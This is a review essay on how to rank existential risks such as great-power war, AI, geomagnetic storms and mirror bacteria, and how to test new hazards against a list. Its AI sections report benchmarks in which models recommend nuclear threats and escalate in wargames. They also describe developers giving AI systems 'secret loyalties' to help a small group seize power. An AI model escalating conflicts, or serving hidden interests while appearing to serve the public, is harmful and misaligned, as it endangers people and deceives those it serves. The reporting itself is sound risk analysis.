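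Rivalry can weaken safety rules long before a war. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how politicians and industry leaders, especially in the United States, use talk of an arms race to argue against regulating AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant revised their scores after concluding that competitors cutting corners on safety could cause severe harms. The same expert thought that competition might worsen geopolitical tensions, or that those tensions might worsen competition. These informed judgements don't measure the size of the effect.

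In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants in a laboratory game where they chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. But each unsafe choice also raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

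Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between maximum risks of 60% and 90%. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. In a later, exploratory analysis, a rival's unsafe choice multiplied a player's odds of choosing unsafe development in the next round by about 1.8.

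The effect of falling behind, which gave the study its title, was less certain. It was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The results suggest that rivals copy each other's risks, but they don't show how much a war would change the behaviour of companies and governments, whose decisions involve many people and far higher stakes.

### AI in military decisions

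AI could also make nuclear war more likely by influencing the advice leaders receive. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI models 151 expert-written scenarios in which different countries made the decisions. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and no model recommended using the weapons more than 1.9% of the time.

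The models were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, a model gave the same answer every time on only 43% of the escalation prompts. An official who asked once could mistake a chance result for firm advice.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. North Korea and Israel are the exceptions, and seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Even where humans keep control of the decision, AI could still shape the options they see.

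Longer simulations gave more alarming results. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play opposing leaders in 21 nuclear crises. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose to make concessions or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence. One model lost every game without a deadline because it held back, but in games with a deadline it became willing to use nuclear weapons and won 75% of them. A model that acts cautiously in one test may therefore act aggressively in another.

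Training language models on human ratings of their answers may make them less prone to sudden escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier wargame in which all five models were prone to it, and the worst was the only one without this training.

These studies measure what models recommend in invented crises. To estimate how much AI changes the risk of nuclear war, a reviewer would have to assume how often leaders consult such models and how often they follow the advice. The reviewer would also have to compare the result with the risk without AI, since leaders might escalate anyway. AI could even lower the risk if it corrected more errors than it introduced.

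### Climate, conflict and institutions

The rise in the chance of war from 20% to 22% in the worked example is an assumption. Evidence that droughts contribute to civil wars would support it only partly, because the example concerns wars between great powers. Ord thinks the link works mainly by using up countries' willingness to cooperate. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk consider climate change a much bigger existential risk than he does, largely because of indirect effects like this and the danger that civilisation would collapse.

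Conflict can in turn make other threats, including climate change, harder to manage. 80,000 Hours notes that in 2022 China withdrew from climate talks with the United States because of tensions over Taiwan. It also notes that, after the invasion of Ukraine that year, the Russian delegation reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the treaty against biological weapons. These cases show that tension can interrupt cooperation, but not how much more dangerous this made the world.

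There is some quantitative evidence that one crisis draws effort away from others. In *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues analysed publications that mention global catastrophic or existential risk. In 2020, publications on pandemics increased while those on every other topic fell or stayed level, although scientific publishing as a whole didn't dip. Researchers had probably switched to Covid-19. This is a small example, and a year of fewer papers on other risks may not have made anyone less safe.

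Catastrophes don't always weaken institutions. After the Second World War, the victors set up new international bodies and spent heavily on rebuilding Europe, though a much larger disaster might leave no country rich enough to do the same. A reviewer who assumes that every catastrophe makes the next one more likely should explain why recovery and reform wouldn't offset some of the damage.

### Do separate rankings mislead?

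In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp argue that existing ways of studying existential risk are not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm. They say the field needs, among other things, more comprehensive tools for assessing risk. In the 2024 version, they add that the dominant approach rests on ethical assumptions most people don't share. If they are right, a ranking could be misleading even if it included every link between the threats.

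Jehn and colleagues describe a wider criticism of studying each hazard separately, which is Ord's approach. Researchers who study ordinary disasters usually divide risk into the hazard, the people exposed to it, their vulnerability and their response. Dependence on imported food, for example, would make a country vulnerable to a nuclear winter, a pandemic that stopped trade, or a failure of the Atlantic circulation. A list of hazards omits that dependence, although reducing it would help in all three cases.

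Research on "polycrisis" examines how crises in different systems, such as food, finance and politics, can combine to do more harm than they would separately. If the harm comes mostly from the combination, dividing it among the threats may be arbitrary. Levine quotes the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who similarly considered it meaningless to divide causation when several causes act together.

Ord would reply that the estimates can include interactions. He measures a risk factor by how much total risk would fall without it, which allows war to be compared directly with AI or asteroids. The figures may be guesses, but leaving out an interaction amounts to guessing that it has no effect.

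This reply works well for a few important links, but less well for a complete model. Five threats have 20 possible one-way links between pairs, not counting combinations of three or more, and a reviewer who guessed them all could produce almost any ranking.

Another difficulty is that a broad risk factor can account for nearly all of a risk without explaining it. Levine notes that counting everyone over 15 as "exposed" would make age responsible for 100% of breast cancer. "Poor governance" could account for nearly all existential risk in the same way. Ord worries that people will use the idea of risk factors to justify popular work they already wanted to do, and neglect more specific dangers.

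Ord's own figures show how much the order might change:

| Threat | Ord's direct estimate | Approximate fall in total risk if it were removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 10 points, or more if AI worsens other threats |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 3.3 points |
| Great-power war | None | 1.7 points |
| Climate change | 0.1% | 0.1–1 point |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.1 points, plus any indirect effect |

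Great-power war, which previously had no entry, ranks third, and climate change could pass nuclear war. AI and engineered pandemics stay on top, partly because the most important interactions involve them. War matters so much in these estimates mainly because it could make dangerous technologies more dangerous. Interactions could also widen AI's lead, since removing AI would prevent any pandemics and wars it would have caused. They would narrow that lead if AI turned out to be important for preventing other catastrophes.

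A larger share doesn't necessarily make a threat a better target for extra work. 80,000 Hours guesses that reducing the chance of great-power conflict is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific risk by the same amount. Suppose the same effort could cut either the chance of war by 1% or the risk from engineered pandemics by 10%. It would remove 0.012 percentage points of existential risk through war, using the 1.2 points from the worked example, or 0.33 through pandemics, using Ord's estimate. Under these assumptions, preventing war would be the better choice only for people with unusual skills or opportunities in diplomacy, or for those who also give great weight to the deaths a war would cause even if humanity survived.

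## How should a newly found hazard be tested against the list?

Ord's table sets aside a 1 in 30 risk for dangers that nobody has yet foreseen. Someone who hears of a possible new danger has to decide whether it belongs among the five threats, and where. These six steps put the cheapest checks first:

1. Decide whether the hazard is new or is another route to a threat already on the list. A new route raises that threat's estimate and doesn't need its own line.
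2. Check whether humanity's long survival limits the risk. It does so only if people faced the same hazard, in similar conditions, for most of human history.
3. Write out each step from the first event to the catastrophe, and find the step with the weakest support.
4. Ask specialists in the relevant sciences to attack the argument, starting with that step. Some of them should have no stake in the answer.
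5. Compare the result with the threat it would displace, using the same outcome and the same period.
6. Set a date for a second look, or name an event that would prompt one.

### Why first estimates tend to be alarming

People rarely write about a possible hazard that looked harmless at first, so the ones that reach a reviewer have usually frightened somebody. This is the optimizer's curse, and it happens before the review begins. The first person to describe a hazard may also know more about how it could do harm than about what would stop it, because the obstacles are often studied in another field.

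Figures can also grow as authors copy them from one another. Roodman (2015), in *Geomagnetic Storms*, traced one case back to May 1921, when a solar storm sent strong currents through Swedish telegraph lines. The engineer David Stenquist looked at which wires had melted and concluded that the voltage had exceeded 6.3 volts per kilometre but had not reached 20, and he estimated it at about 10. An encyclopedia later gave the range as 6.3 to 20, and a 1992 conference paper reported 20 as a recorded value.

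The analyst John Kappenman then used the figure of 20 to argue that a once-in-a-century storm could be ten times as strong as the one that blacked out Québec in 1989. His scenario, in which 365 large transformers were at risk in regions where 130 million people live, appeared in an often-cited National Research Council report. Kappenman had also compared the 1921 storm's peak at one place with a figure for a wide area in the 1989 storm. When Roodman compared single peaks with single peaks, the 1921 storm no longer looked clearly stronger than those of the 1980s.

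### Asteroid 2024 YR4

An alarming estimate can also fall sharply without having been wrong. Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024 and soon found that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that the agency's estimate of the chance of impact reached 3.1% on 18 February 2025, the highest it had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. It fell to 1.5% the next day, then to 0.28%, and within days to 0.004%.

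The estimated chance of an impact can rise before it falls because astronomers can't calculate exactly where an asteroid will be in eight years, only a region of possible positions. Suppose the region is a strip 100 Earth-widths long, with Earth somewhere inside it. The chance of an impact is then about 1%. If new observations shorten the strip to 32 widths and Earth is still inside, the chance rises to about 3%. Further observations usually leave Earth outside the strip, and the chance falls to almost zero. The European Space Agency (ESA), in *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025), calls this rise and fall a well-understood pattern.

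If 100 asteroids each had an accurately calculated 1% chance of hitting Earth, about 33 of them would reach 3% at some point, and one of those would hit. The 3% figure already accounts for the other 32 false alarms, so a reviewer who lowered it because such figures usually fall to near zero would be counting them twice. The first estimate for a speculative hazard, by contrast, should be lowered because of how the hazard came to the reviewer's attention.

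The same pattern has occurred before and since. In 2004, the asteroid Apophis briefly had a 2.7% chance of hitting Earth, according to FOX Weather's *Why chances of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth just dropped by half* (2025). That alarm ended within days, when astronomers found Apophis in observations made three months before its discovery (*Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4 during a Torino scale level 3 alert*, 2026). The chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon rose from 0.8% to 4.3% before NASA (2026) ruled that out too.

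None of this could have changed the ranking. The asteroid is 40 to 90 metres wide, big enough to severely damage one region but far too small to cause a global catastrophe. Asteroids were also already on Ord's list, so the test would have ended at its first step.

### Geomagnetic storms

A geomagnetic storm occurs when a cloud of magnetised gas from the sun disturbs Earth's magnetic field. The changing field drives currents through long power lines, which can damage the transformers that grids depend on. Some fear that a very strong storm could leave whole continents without electricity for months or years. Power grids are too recent for the survival record to rule this out.

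The strongest geomagnetic storm since the industrial revolution was probably the Carrington event of 1859, which disrupted telegraphs and did little other harm. Scientists estimate that it weakened the magnetic field near the equator by about 850 nanotesla. The largest storm measured since 1957, in March 1989, weakened the field by 589 nanotesla. It shut down Québec's grid for some hours and destroyed two transformers.

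In 2012 the astronomer Peter Riley put the chance of another storm as large as Carrington at 12% per decade, a figure that David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, later examined. Riley had assumed that storm sizes follow a power law, without testing this against other distributions. The assumption strongly affects estimates for the largest storms. Suppose half of all storms above 100 nanotesla also exceed 200. If the share then halves with every further 100 nanotesla (an exponential distribution), one in 128 of the storms above 100 exceeds 800, compared with one in eight if the share halves with every doubling in size (a power law).

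Roodman used extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a dataset. It allows for both of these shapes and for a hard upper limit, and the data determine which one is used. He applied it to 373 storms from 1957 to 2014, as he explained on Open Philanthropy's blog. The largest storms fitted a thinner tail than Riley's, and the estimate fell to 0.33% per decade.

Roodman revised his estimate two years later in *Updating My Risk Estimate for the Geomagnetic "Big One"* (2017). His first method had relied on formulas that work well only with large samples, but there had been few very large storms. He tested the alternatives on millions of artificial data sets. Most of the supposed 95% ranges contained the true value only 85–90% of the time. The likelihood ratio test, an older method, did much better and gave a far wider range. A separate correction doubled his central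 estimate.

| Analysis | Chance of a Carrington-size storm per decade | 95% range | Per century at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riley, 2012 | 12% | Not given | 72% |
| Roodman, 2015 | 0.33% | 0–4.0% | 3.3% |
| Roodman, 2017 | 0.70% | 0–11.6% | 6.8% |

The top of Roodman's new range almost reaches Riley's figure. That alarming estimate was probably too high, but Roodman's first correction was too confident. An early sign of this overconfidence came in 2015, when Roodman noticed that his 0.33% estimate implied only about a 7% chance of a Carrington-size storm in the two centuries since the industrial revolution, yet one had happened.

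All these figures are for a storm, which need not cause a catastrophe. In *The risk of geomagnetic storms to the grid*, Roodman (2015) put the chance of catastrophe, meaning a humanitarian disaster after a very long blackout, at "well under 1%/decade". The 2017 revision alone didn't change his overall view much, because it was still unclear to him how much harm a storm twice as strong as the 1989 storm would do.

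The weakest step in the argument is from a storm to mass deaths. Roodman puts the chance of a Carrington-size storm at 6.8% per century. At that rate, about 59% of such storms would have to kill a tenth of humanity to match the superforecasters' 4% for a nuclear catastrophe. Nothing in the record suggests a share close to that. But at the top of Roodman's range for the chance of a storm, 6% would be enough. Storms belong below nuclear war for now, and a reviewer would learn more from testing how transformers and grids cope than from further statistics about the sun.

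### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, but life uses mostly one. All known organisms build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed parts. A mirror bacterium would be built from molecules of the opposite handedness. Nobody has made one, and evolution couldn't produce one from existing life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should try, though they thought that making one was probably at least a decade away.

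They worry that much less would kill a mirror bacterium than an ordinary one, because immune systems, predators and the viruses that kill bacteria mostly recognise their targets by shape. A mirror bacterium might find less to eat, but it could still spread through soil and water, infect people, animals and plants, and become impossible to remove.

A mirror bacterium that infected people would count as an engineered pathogen. But mirror bacteria might also destroy crops and wild species, which fits none of the five threats, and closed borders would not keep out something that lived in the soil, so they need their own entry on the list. Humanity's survival so far can't be used to put an upper limit on the risk, because mirror bacteria have never existed. Some sceptics argue that their absence from nature shows that they couldn't compete with ordinary life. Agashe, Binder and colleagues (2026)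 reply in *Comment on “Ecological constraints to mirror life”* that they are absent because ordinary life had no way to evolve into them.

The warning about mirror bacteria followed an unusually deliberate search for flaws in the argument. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a 2019 workshop where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists, with no immunologist present, thought making mirror bacteria would be an exciting project. Kevin Esvelt of MIT later took his worries to the microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman put the argument to ecologists and immunologists, and none of them could dismiss it. Most of the 38 scientists had been sceptical at first, so here expert scrutiny made the hazard look worse.

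The scrutiny wasn't fully independent. Open Philanthropy had funded Esvelt's work on the subject and also helps pay for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which several of the scientists founded to study the risk. That is a reason to give more weight to critics from outside the group.

Several scientists have questioned the warning about mirror organisms. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, told Ornes that such organisms are far beyond present-day science. In an earlier comment, Zhu (2025) noted how abruptly the discussion had moved to hard limits on basic research. The biologist Andy Ellington puts the danger at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported a complaint that the warning included too little about existing drugs and the immune system's capacity to respond.

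The critics have shown that the body would have some immune defences. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* says that antibodies can already recognise some mirror amino acids, but that this response would probably not be enough. Slides from a National Academies workshop argue that a mirror germ's tools for attacking human cells wouldn't fit them. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, answer that the germ could still do harm just by continuing to grow inside the body. They compare the likely effect to inherited immune disorders that kill 40% or more of patients despite aggressive treatment, though they admit the comparison is imperfect. They expect some existing antibiotics to work, but antibiotics usually need the immune system's help to clear an infection.

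The sharpest dispute is about ecology. *Ecological constraints to mirror life*, a 2026 modelling paper, found that competition and scarce food would make mirror organisms "highly unlikely" to become widespread. Agashe and colleagues reply that the models produce this result when mirror bacteria die as fast as ordinary ones. When the same models include predators that eat only ordinary bacteria, mirror bacteria can often invade.

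A population grows if it reproduces faster than it dies. Suppose ordinary bacteria in a pond reproduce and die at the same rate, 100% a day, and mirror bacteria reproduce at only 40%. The mirror bacteria might die at 20% a day and spread if predators and viruses cause most deaths among ordinary bacteria, or die at 60% and disappear if most of those deaths have other causes. Whether they would spread probably differs from place to place, and researchers can study parts of the question with individual mirror molecules, without building an organism. A speaker quoted in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) said that significant evidence for judging the threat is lacking.

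The comparison with the list is therefore very loose. Suppose three things must happen: somebody creates a mirror bacterium this century, it gets out and spreads widely, and the damage ends humanity's potential. The table gives each step the same illustrative probability.

| Probability of each step | Existential risk this century | Place on Ord's figures |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 8,000 | Below nuclear war and climate change |
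| 20% | 1 in 125 | Between engineered pandemics and nuclear war |
| 50% | 1 in 8 | Above AI |

Nobody has the evidence to choose between these rows. If they were equally likely, the average would be 4.4%, above engineered pandemics, but nearly all of that would come from the last row. A reviewer could reasonably rank mirror bacteria third for existential risk, as long as she marks the ranking as provisional and publishes the range.

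Policymakers don't need to wait for a better estimate of the risk, since Adamala and colleagues expect few benefits from mirror bacteria that safer methods couldn't provide. Ornes reports that UNESCO has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation won't fund research leading to them. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) calls prevention the only reliable defence. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that Britain's main research funder has gone less far, only listing mirror biology in its guidance on potential misuse.

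It is harder to decide where research should stop. Adamala would stop short of making mirror ribosomes, the structures that would let a cell make mirror proteins, while Zhu wants to develop them because they could help produce medicines. If a laboratory announced that it had made one, that would be a good time to repeat the whole test.

### AI-enabled power grabs

A small group using AI to seize lasting power would be a new route to an AI catastrophe, so this hazard fails the first step and doesn't get a separate entry. It still raises the estimate for AI. 80,000 Hours is concerned partly because of "secret loyalties", where developers train an AI system to advance their own interests while it seems to serve the public. Such systems could spread through companies, ministries and armed forces before anyone noticed.

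The earlier figures were 0.8–6% for power grabs and 9.9% for loss of control. If the two routes were independent, the total for AI would be between 10.6% and 15.5%. They probably overlap, since a ruler who replaced his soldiers with AI systems could also lose control of those systems. Either way, AI stays first and its lead grows a little.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that such a regime could last indefinitely, and the best people to criticize it are historians and political scientists who study how dictatorships fall. 80,000 Hours concedes that the problem may be less pressing than it thinks, or may add little if people deal with the other problems on its list. It would be sensible to reassess the problem when a government first lets AI systems do work that soldiers or officials could have refused to do.

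### How much risk should a reviewer reserve for the unknown?

Nick Bostrom gives a reason to keep a reserve like Ord's in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white (helpful) or grey (mixed), but a black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to care. For example, nuclear weapons need materials that are very hard to produce, and nobody knew that in advance.

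The clean record is weak evidence about the next century. Suppose a reviewer starts with no view on what share of inventions are black balls, and expects this century to bring a tenth as many inventions as all of history. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for such cases, gives a 9% chance of at least one black ball. If she expects half as many inventions as in all of history, the chance is 33%. Both figures are probably too high, because the rule starts by treating an urn of only black balls as just as plausible as an urn with none. But older inventions were less powerful, so past luck may be a poor guide to the risk from new ones.

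Another approach is to count how often the list has grown. The dates below are judgements, and other choices would be reasonable.

| Threat | Early serious warning | Wide recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Great-power war | 1898, Ivan Bloch's *The Future of War* | 1920, founding of the League of Nations |
| Nuclear war | 1945, scientists who worked on the bomb | 1945, Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| Engineered pandemics | 1970, the biologist Joshua Lederberg | 1972, treaty banning biological weapons |
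| Climate change | 1965, advisers to President Johnson | 1988, founding of the IPCC |
| AI | 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing | 2015, open letter after the Future of Life Institute's conference |

Judging by when each threat became widely recognised, the list has gained one about every 24 years, or roughly four per century. If that continued, and each new threat had on average half the century left to do its harm, the reserve would depend on how dangerous a typical new threat is. Ord's direct estimates for the five threats average 2.7%, which gives a reserve of about 5%. Using their median of 0.1% instead gives 0.2%. His 3.3% lies between the two results, though towards the top, and the average is probably too high for a new threat because AI accounts for most of it.

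The early warnings for all five threats, however, came before 1971. Wide recognition followed 64 years later for AI and 23 years later for climate change. Mirror bacteria also had an early warning. Ornes reports that chemists at Purdue University briefly pointed out the danger after another team made the first mirror protein in 1992, 32 years before the warning in *Science*. The next threat to join the list may already be described in a published paper that nobody has followed up.

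When a hazard moves from the reserve to the list, its risk should normally move with it. A reviewer who gives mirror bacteria 0.8% would cut a 3.3% reserve to 2.5%, unless the discovery convinces her that more such hazards remain undiscovered. The rest of the reserve can't justify spending on a defence against any specific hazard, but it can justify spending on food stocks and other measures that would help in many disasters, and on a few people to apply these six steps to old and new warnings.
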